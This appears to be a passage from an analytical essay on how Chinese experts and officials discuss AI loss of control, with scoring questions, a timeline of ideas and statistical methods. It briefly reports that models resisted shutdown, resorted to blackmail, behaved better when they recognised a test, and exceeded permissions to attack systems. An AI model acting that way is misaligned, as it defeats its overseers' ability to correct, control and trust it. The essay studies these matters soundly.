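Writers who repeat an official phrase can also make a real argument. Wang Yingchun's commentary on the CAC's website explained an official text but also made a substantive point about human survival. Weng Chunlu, a less senior writer, is a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials. His *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) ("From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance") used the official phrase "bottom-line thinking", which means preparing for the worst, to discuss an AI "Chernobyl". He criticised earlier research for neglecting who creates a risk and how its effects reach later generations, and proposed safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems.

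Weng submitted the article on 9 April 2025, sixteen days before the Politburo's second session on AI. Here too, Weng may have used the official phrase either for protection or out of habit.

### Four questions to ask of a text

According to Howard Wang, official phrases often take two competing priorities and insist that the Party pursue both. "Equal emphasis on development and security" is typical, since it gives an official no help when the two conflict. The following questions are about what such phrases leave out:

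1. Does the author describe how people would lose control?
2. Does the author disagree with a named view?
3. Does the author rank the danger against others?
4. Does the author propose something costly?

The first question matters because *shikong* is so vague that an author who uses it without explaining its meaning tells the reader very little. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of the word for AI. CISS distinguished two meanings, one in which a system stops following rules or people's wishes and another in which people lose the ability to operate and manage it.

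The second and fourth questions need conditions. A Chinese author risks nothing by criticising Washington, so the opposing view should be one that people in China hold. The burden should also fall at least partly on China. *China Daily*'s support for a pause in 2023 would barely pass, because the pause would have mainly restricted American companies.

A commentary in *Science and Technology Daily* and an essay by the legal scholar Zhou Hui get very different scores, with 1 for a clear yes, ½ for a partial answer and 0 for a no. The commentary, from early 2026, responded to a craze for the AI agent OpenClaw and was headlined "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable" in Sheehan's translation. Zhou works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and his essay, which Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, calls for a comprehensive AI law.

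| Question | *Science and Technology Daily* | Zhou Hui |
|---|---|---|
| How would people lose control? | 0: "controllable" is a slogan, and the subject is public anxiety | ½: cites scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival |
| Does it oppose a named view? | 0: objects to hype about AI, not to a view about control | 1: rejects "develop first, regulate later" |
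| Does it rank the danger? | 0 | 0: catastrophe is a side issue in the essay |
| Does it propose something costly? | 0: asks companies and online platforms to tone down the hype | 1: would let the State Council suspend high-risk AI |
| Total | 0 | 2½ |

The commentary's last score is the most debatable because companies do profit from hype, but the newspaper only appealed to their restraint. The scores also rely on summaries by Sheehan and Concordia AI, which may omit a relevant argument. The commentary is still valuable for its discussion of anxiety. A zero means only that it doesn't add to the debate over loss of control, despite its headline.

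Zhou's proposal is hard to read as a declaration of loyalty. He wanted a legal "safety valve" that would let the central government temporarily stop the development or deployment of a particular technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Although he did not ask for AI in general to slow down, the proposal is more radical than it first appears, because the State Council could use this power against a Chinese company without waiting for an agreement with the United States. Zhou was also pressing for a comprehensive law that the legislature did not treat as urgent, and he admitted that legal scholars disagreed about whether China needed one.

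Some texts would score quite differently from one page to another. In January 2026 Hu Naying's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research report on AI safety governance"). The preface, which calls for embedding a "safety core" in the "flywheel" of development, would score nothing. Thirteen pages into the main text, however, the Academy describes American experiments in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs of a scenario where it was about to be shut down. It also discusses models that behave better when they recognise a test.

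### A medium-to-low priority

The Academy had given its view of loss of control more directly two months earlier. In a separate 58-page report, published on 24 November 2025, it proposed ranking AI risks by how severe they were, how likely they were and how mature the technology behind them was. Concordia AI describes the result:

| Priority | Kind of risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious dangers that already exist in current systems | Severe and likely |
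| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Less severe, but likely and based on mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-aware AGI and loss of control | Extremely severe, but unlikely soon and based on immature technology |
| Low | Uses of AI that are still at the trial stage, or whose harm is limited | Little present threat |

The Academy therefore thought data leaks from chatbots deserved attention before AI that nobody could stop, though it still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for the latter. No official phrase required this ranking, and the Academy's reasons are clear enough to dispute, so the ranking is some of the better evidence that Chinese institutions were thinking about the subject.

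A weakness of the method is that two of its three criteria favour dangers that already exist, which puts a future catastrophe at a disadvantage however bad it would be. Some preparations also have to begin while the technology is immature. The ranking may have become outdated quickly, because by October 2026 Hu Naying was reporting that models in the Academy's own tests had exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems. By the Academy's own criteria, that would be a reason to rank loss of control higher.

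The Academy's tests seem to have matched its ranking. Jeffrey Ding noted in his newsletter ChinAI that the Academy's April 2024 safety benchmark covered models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, gave loss of control more prominence. In an interview about technological competition with the United States, she named two global dangers: losing control of advanced AI that learns by itself, and great powers misjudging each other until a confrontation escalated beyond their control. Concordia AI describes the interview as sharply critical of Washington, which Li accused of waging a "tech war" to contain China.

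Although those accusations score no points on the second question, they make the warning somewhat more informative, because Li could have made her case against the United States without mentioning runaway AI. But she supported the warning by citing the UN secretary-general, and her conclusion, that the world needed to balance security and development, is close to the official formula. She would score perhaps half a point for singling out the danger.

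### People who doubt the technology

Some prominent Chinese experts disagree with official enthusiasm for AI because they think the technology is overrated. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, collects their remarks. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people generalised from isolated successes and promised too much. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". Even the CAC's chief engineer, Sun Weimin, said that large models were overhyped and still far from being real tools of production.

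In a June 2025 column carried by the Taipei Times, Catherine Thorbecke argued that the more Xi promotes AI, the less likely people are to question it in public. But Zhu and Sun had publicly questioned it that April. In July Xi himself asked whether every province needed to develop AI and computing power, which must have made it easier to complain about waste.

These critics show that a well-placed expert could contradict a favoured policy, but their criticism has little to do with loss of control. Fu's article also includes Andrew Yao's warnings about "existential risks", but Yao's fear depends on AI becoming very powerful, while the other critics doubted that large models were as useful as people claimed. Someone who shared the critics' doubts would have good reason to give loss of control a low priority. Counting them and Yao together under "scepticism" would make the debate over AI catastrophe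 look larger than it was. Gao Wen and Yao's different views on how soon AGI might arrive are more relevant.

### Are the experts sincere?

An expert can give a detailed warning without believing it. In June 2025 the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about AI's risks. If he was right, Chinese scientists' statements might be meant to reassure foreigners or encourage them to slow down while Chinese laboratories carried on.

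The essay on Chinese scientists in the newsletter logogram is partly a reply to this suspicion. Its author is Karson Elmgren, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) who has also worked at RAND and OpenAI, according to IAPS's *Karson Elmgren*. The newsletter's opening post, *Introducing Logogram*, gives only the author's first name, but the directory Reletter lists the full name.

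Elmgren points out that most of the statements are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences at events in China, and nobody promoted them in English. This would be a very ineffective way to deceive foreigners. Whatever the speakers intended, the statements mainly affected Chinese listeners, who regard these scientists as among the most authoritative voices on AI.

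This is a good answer to the claim that the scientists are putting on a show for foreigners. It doesn't rule out other kinds of insincerity, because *biaotai* is aimed at a Chinese audience, which also awards most grants and promotions. Elmgren accepts that some experts may comment on safety to present themselves as part of a global class of far-sighted thinkers, and thinks this is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Elmgren also chose three scientists who were unusually vocal, so they can't represent the whole profession.

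Some messages are indeed meant first for foreigners. In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, told the UN Security Council that AI should stay under human control at all times. Concordia AI found the speech consistent with China's wish for the UN to lead on AI governance. A year later Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote about cooperation on AI safety for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, and her institute published a Chinese translation. But according to Pekingnology, the expert Xue Lan discussed AI's risks for readers at home in July 2026, in the Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*.

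A statement that fits badly with the official line is better evidence of sincerity. Zhang Bo has often argued that intelligence and control are in tension. If people want intelligent machines, he said, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'", and must allow them some freedom and initiative. Officials demand AI that is *always* under human control, and Zhang's argument implies that such AI would be less intelligent. No one would say that to show loyalty, although Zhang has a commercial reason to stress how difficult control is, since he holds a post at a company that sells AI security.

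How people spend their budgets is also informative. Elmgren credits Zhou Bowen with supporting one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou presented the laboratory's "SafeWork" projects as a move from making AI safe to making safe AI, but Elmgren found that the main model was not trained in an obviously different way from usual. Several of the other projects were about hallucinations, checking AI-written code or using computing power efficiently. Zhou's concern about safety is probably real, but the name "SafeWork" is not good evidence of it.

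### Worry about jobs, and worry about the worry

Fear of losing jobs to AI became a real policy concern in China much faster than fear of losing control. In early 2024, Sheehan asked roughly a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks over the coming decade, and they ranked job loss sixth. When he repeated the survey in early 2026, job loss came second, just behind misinformation, and both were far ahead of the other risks, including catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific, but the result is consistent with the Academy's ranking.

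Judged by the four questions, the discussion of jobs also looks like real debate. It is obvious how a robotaxi replaces a driver. The second version of TC260's framework warned of a significant fall in demand for traditional labour. A Beijing arbitrator then ruled that a company had broken labour law by dismissing a worker because AI could do the job, and Xinhua argued that employers should not pass the risks of new technology on to their staff. The ruling imposes a cost on Chinese companies, which no official has yet done over loss of control. The labour ministry has moved more slowly. It promised policy documents on AI and employment in January 2026, but nothing concrete had appeared two months later.

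As officials grew more worried about jobs, they also grew more worried about public anxiety and tried to calm it. The commentary in *Science and Technology Daily* was part of this effort, and in March *People's Daily* explained why AI was not stealing people's "rice bowls". So official concern about a danger does not always make it easier to sound alarmed about it. Frightened workers can strike or protest, as taxi drivers in Wuhan may have done, and the Party watches closely for that. Few people are likely to protest over superintelligence, which may be one reason officials have left scientists fairly free to discuss it.

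## Testing whether discussion followed or preceded the leadership

If officials left scientists fairly free to talk about superintelligence, we would expect scientists to have raised its main dangers before officials did. Comparing when each group first raised each idea can test this. It can't show whether official statements then brought more people into the discussion. Testing that would require counts of articles, papers or posts before and after each statement.

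### Who used each idea first

The table gives dates for five ideas. "First Chinese use" includes work by Chinese authors and statements signed by Chinese scientists, but not translations of foreign work. "Top leader" means a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. The table counts months from the first Chinese use, so a negative number means an official document came first. Where only the year of the first use is known, the table gives a range.

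| Idea | First prominent Chinese use found | First official document found | First top-leader statement found | Months to document | Months to leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control, or losing it | Jiang Xiaoyuan, 2015 | Science ministry committee's norms, September 2021 | Xi's governance initiative, October 2023 | 69–80 | 94–105 |
| Self-replication | Red lines signed in Beijing, March 2024 | TC260 standard on generative AI, February 2024 | None found | −1 | None |
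| Intelligence explosion | Huang Tiejun, January 2015 | TC260's second framework, September 2025 | None found | 128 | None |
| Extinction | Zhao Tingyang, 2018 | TC260's third framework, September 2026 | Li Qiang, January 2024, on one reading | 93–104 | 61–72 |
| Slowing down | Zhou Zhihua, January 2018 | None found | None found | None after 107 | None after 107 |

Self-replication is the only idea that an official document seems to have mentioned first. In February 2024 TC260 finished a standard on the security of generative AI. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes it as mostly about content. For example, companies had to check samples of their training data. But the standard also mentioned "long-term" risks, including self-replication, without concrete measures against them. In Wasil and Durgin's translation, companies must "treat with caution" AI that can deceive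 people, copy itself or modify itself.

Chinese and foreign scientists agreed on their red lines in Beijing a month later. When TC260 described self-replication in its September 2024 framework, it may therefore have reused its own standard instead of borrowing from the scientists. But a one-month gap is weak evidence of who influenced whom, and researchers abroad had discussed the idea before either text appeared.

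The entry for Premier Li Qiang depends on which summary of his Davos remarks is right. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China*, he spoke of red lines that AI must not cross "in order to avoid existential risks". Caixin's version is much milder, with the red line described as a way to make sure that technology benefits society. If Concordia AI's summary is accurate, Li raised the danger 32 months before a standards committee put human survival into its principles.

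Some of the other dates depend on what counts as the same idea. In 2015, Huang wrote only that a machine brain could improve itself repeatedly. His 2021 paper with Gao Wen used the term "intelligence explosion", and measuring from that paper shortens the gap from 128 months to 51. Counting the "self-modify" clause in TC260's standard as the first official mention would shorten it further, to 32. For human control, the first official mention could be the State Council's call for "controllable" AI in July 2017, only 19 to 30 months after Jiang. Experts still come first under all these choices.

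Failing to find a statement by a leader does not prove that none was made, because leaders say things that are never published. Concordia AI, whose staff were present when Li Qiang opened the 2025 World AI Conference, noted that he discussed some topics in more depth than the published summary did.

Experts are also more likely to come first in the table, whatever their influence, because China has thousands of AI researchers and journalists but few official documents on AI. If a hundred scientists and one official were each equally likely to be the first to mention an idea, a scientist would be first about 99 times in 100. The dates are good evidence that the leadership did not introduce most of these ideas to China, but they do not show that its statements had no effect afterwards.

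### Counting before and after a statement

A common method for this kind of question is the interrupted time series. A researcher counts something every month, such as newspaper articles that use *shikong* about AI, and fits one straight line to the months before an official statement and another to the months after it. A single equation covers both:

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D*ₜ + β₃(*t* − *T*)*D*ₜ + εₜ

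- *Y*ₜ is the number of articles in month *t*.
- *t* is the month, counted from the start of the data.
- *T* is the month of the statement.
- *D*ₜ is 0 before month *T* and 1 from month *T* onwards.
- β₀ is where the first line starts, at *t* = 0.
- β₁ is the number of articles gained per month before the statement.
- β₂ is the change in level, meaning the sudden jump or drop in month *T*.
- β₃ is the change in slope, meaning how much faster or slower the count grows afterwards.
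- εₜ is whatever the lines fail to explain in month *t*.

If people took the statement as a cue, β₂ or β₃ should be positive. If discussion was growing anyway and the statement made no difference, β₁ should be positive and the other two close to zero. If people dutifully quoted the statement for a short while and then stopped, β₂ should be positive and β₃ negative.

This method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the statement. A comparison series helps check that assumption. For example, Chinese-language newspapers in Singapore cover much the same foreign AI news but have little reason to follow the Party's cues. If their coverage jumped in the same month, the cause was probably foreign news. Measuring the share of articles on the topic, rather than the raw number, accounts for newspapers publishing more overall. Neighbouring months are also not independent, because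 one event can produce coverage for several months, and researchers who ignore this will be too confident in the result.

A lead–lag test, usually called a Granger test after the economist Clive Granger, does not require choosing a single date. The researcher predicts each month's media coverage from coverage in earlier months, then adds official mentions from those earlier months. If the prediction improves, official mentions lead coverage in the statistical sense. The researcher then swaps the two series to test whether coverage leads official mentions. The results may show that one series leads, that each leads the other, or that neither does.

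One series can predict another without causing it, as Christmas card sales predict Christmas. Two series that both rise for years can also look related when they aren't, so researchers usually test the changes from month to month instead of the totals.

The Chinese case has two further problems. Top leaders made only a handful of important statements on AI risk between 2018 and 2026, which is far too few for this test, so a researcher would need a stand-in such as the monthly number of *People's Daily* articles on the subject. The researcher also has to choose how many months back the test covers. The line about human control took 25 months to get from the science ministry's norms to Xi's initiative, so a test with a three-month window would miss it.

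### An invented example

These monthly counts of articles are invented. A leader makes a speech at the start of month 7.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles (invented) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

The monthly count of articles began rising in month 5 and has grown by 10 every month since, so the speech in month 7 did not change the trend. Someone who compared only the averages, 15 articles a month before the speech and 65 after it, would wrongly conclude that the speech had more than quadrupled discussion.

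The equation gives the wrong answer too. The best straight line through the first six months rises by about 3.7 articles a month and would reach 28 in month 7. The actual count that month is 40, so β₂ is 12. After the speech the count grows by 10 a month, so β₃ is about 6.3. Both look like effects of the speech, but they appear because a single straight line is fitted to four flat months and two rising ones, which understates how fast the count was already growing just before the speech.

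Trying other values of *T* exposes the mistake. The equation fits every count exactly with *T* set to 5, but not with *T* set to 7, so whatever started the rise was already present two months before the speech. It might have been an open letter from abroad, like the one in March 2023. Real counts never fit this exactly, and a researcher would want several years of data from before the speech, not six months. Even then, no choice of *T* can rule out the possibility that the rise would have faded without the speech.

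### Problems with the real dates

The World AI Conference opened on 4 July 2024, the Third Plenum began on 15 July, and its decision became public on 21 July. A monthly count can't separate these events. Weekly counts of news articles or posts might, but a journal article takes far longer to write and publish than the 17 days between the first event and the last.

October 2023 is at least as crowded. Xi announced his initiative on the day that Chinese and foreign scientists began their first dialogue at Ditchley, and the Bletchley summit followed two weeks later. *The State of AI Safety in China* records a good deal of new activity in the months after that:

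- In November and December, Gao Wen wrote two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's Publicity Department, noting the risk that AGI could lead to human extinction.
- In December and January, Alibaba and Tencent published reports that discussed frontier risks at length. Concordia AI knew of no earlier major report of this kind from a Chinese AI developer.
- In January, a working group of a government-backed industry alliance held a meeting on the risks of AGI.

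All of this came after Xi's initiative, but also after Ditchley and Bletchley. Gao had already written in an engineering journal in 2021 that he expected catastrophe from uncontrolled AGI, so he didn't get the idea from Xi. His later articles appeared in a newspaper for Party officials, a much more political place to discuss extinction. Xi's call for human control would have made the subject easier for an editor there to accept. This is only a guess, but it fits the order of events.

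After November 2022, ChatGPT influenced both officials and scientists, which makes it harder to tell whether scientific discussion followed the leadership. Foreign research creates the same difficulty. Sheehan notes that Chinese papers on frontier safety often built on work at Western universities, so their number could rise because Western researchers had published more. A researcher would have to control for foreign discussion and look for any extra Chinese growth after an official statement.

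Publication dates can also mislead, because some experts see drafts early. TC260's standard of February 2024, for example, existed as a draft in October 2023. In the invented example, the rise in month 5 could have come from people who knew what the leader was going to say and were therefore following a cue. Researchers could reduce this problem by using the date of the first public draft and by separating authors whose institutions took part in the drafting from those with no such connection.

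Censorship could make discussion appear to grow after a leader's speech even if it did not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people write 100 posts about AI extinction every month, and censors delete half of them before the speech and a tenth of them after it. Someone who later collects the surviving posts would find 50 a month before the speech and 90 a month after. The speech would have changed what censors tolerated, which matters, but not what people were willing to say. A researcher could tell the difference only with posts saved as they appeared, and it is too late to start saving posts from 2018 that way.

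The choice of keywords also matters because *anquan* is so broad. A search for "AI *anquan*" would find articles about hacking and keeping chatbots politically obedient, as well as articles about loss of control. China Media Project urges caution about the belief that China "cares about the same safety risks" as Americans do, a belief it traces partly to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The count would also have jumped in July 2024 just because newspapers reprinted the plenum's clause.

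Narrower search terms are better. Wasil and Durgin searched for *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险, "existential risk") and *duiqi* (对齐, "alignment"), which officials seldom use as slogans. *Shikong* is useful too, but someone has to read a sample of the results, since the word can also describe a reckless race between companies. "Human control" is less reliable after October 2023. By March 2024 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had included it in one of his "three ensures" for AI, and officials could repeat it without meaning any particular danger.

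Official statements also need sorting by content. In September 2026 the minister of state security published his list of AI's dangers while the government was rejecting American proposals to slow development (Rao 2026). A researcher could reasonably expect more articles about AI's dangers that month but fewer in favour of a pause. Coding the month simply as "official concern about AI" would lead the researcher to expect more articles of every kind.

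### What researchers have counted so far

The most useful numbers are Concordia AI's counts of technical papers. For *The State of AI Safety in China*, its staff collected papers and preprints from April 2023 onward that dealt with frontier AI safety and had substantial contributions from Chinese authors. They included only work on large models and on AI for scientific research. They found an average of 6 papers a month in the first seven months and nearly 15 a month in the next six.

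The increase probably wasn't a strong response to Xi's initiative, even though the dividing line falls just after it, at the end of October 2023. Concordia AI seems to have split the data there because its previous report came out that month. A steady climb from about 2 papers a month to about 18 would give the same two averages. Many of the papers that appeared in November must also have been under way before Xi spoke. And the count isn't given as a share of all papers on large models, which were multiplying on every aspect of the subject in 2023 as researchers everywhere moved to these models.

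Concordia AI identified 11 key research groups, mostly at universities, that had written a substantial portion of the papers. The national total would therefore change noticeably if two or three professors changed direction because of a grant.

In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, wrote in 2025 that the number of such papers had more than doubled over the past year, roughly the year after the Third Plenum. But the monthly average had already grown two and a half times in about half a year before the plenum, so growth afterwards was, if anything, proportionally slower. These figures are too coarse to settle whether discussion followed or preceded the leadership, but they show no surge that began with the plenum. Concordia AI published a new edition of its report on 14 July 2026, three days before Xi's keynote in Shanghai, too early to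 capture any effect of that speech.

Counts of conference forums suggest the same. The World AI Conference had 10 forums on AI safety or governance in 2023 and 15 in 2024, before the plenum met. In 2025, three months after the Politburo's session on AI, Concordia AI counted 16. The number had barely changed, but safety became more prominent on the programme. For the first time, one of the conference's main sessions was explicitly about safety, and an official of the state planning agency used it to confirm that China's AI safety institute had government support.

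Zheng Nanning gave his warning about self-improving AI at the same conference, three months after lecturing the Politburo. According to Concordia AI, he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before, so he might have taken the Politburo session as a sign that he could. But he had also helped inform the leaders at that session, so his case alone can't show who influenced whom.

Opinion surveys are less helpful. In March 2024 The Paper, a state-backed news site, ran a poll in which 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35. *The State of AI Safety in China* points out that it was unclear what the poll meant by "loss of control", and that it did not ask people to weigh AI's dangers against its benefits. In the 2021 survey by Zeng and Sun, 68% expected strong AI to pose an existential risk.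 The two surveys asked different questions of different kinds of people, so comparing them can't show whether opinion moved after Xi's initiative.

People who report fearing a danger from AI in a survey can still be optimistic about AI overall. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) described high levels of optimism among both Chinese policymakers and the public. To detect the effect of an official statement, a pollster would have to ask a representative sample the same question before and after it, and no known Chinese poll has done this for loss of control.

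The best model for social media is the study of Weibo in the first weeks of COVID-19, which used a random sample of accounts. No known study has done the same for AI loss of control on Weibo or Zhihu. Duff's readership study can't show a trend in the whole subject, because it covers only articles about four Western essays. Howard Wang's yearly counts of a security slogan in Chinese newspapers come closer, and a researcher could do the same for *shikong* month by month.

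Research on whether the public or the leadership sets the agenda in China mostly covers subjects other than AI loss of control. Wang Shaoguang found that policy changed three to five years after public criticism. Most of the gaps in the table of ideas are longer, perhaps because runaway AI had not yet harmed anyone. Like the table, Wang's finding relies mainly on the order of events.

No known study has directly tested whether Chinese discussion of AI loss of control followed or preceded the leadership's statements, though one may exist, since nobody seems to have searched the Chinese-language journals thoroughly. Part of the test would be fairly easy to run. Concordia AI keeps its papers in a database, so a researcher could count them by month and divide by the number of all Chinese papers on large models. The researcher could then compare the results before and after the leadership's statements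 in October 2023, July 2024 and April 2025, and do the same for some months when no leader said anything. This would cover only scientists, so journalists and internet users, who have more reason to wait for a cue, would need a separate count.
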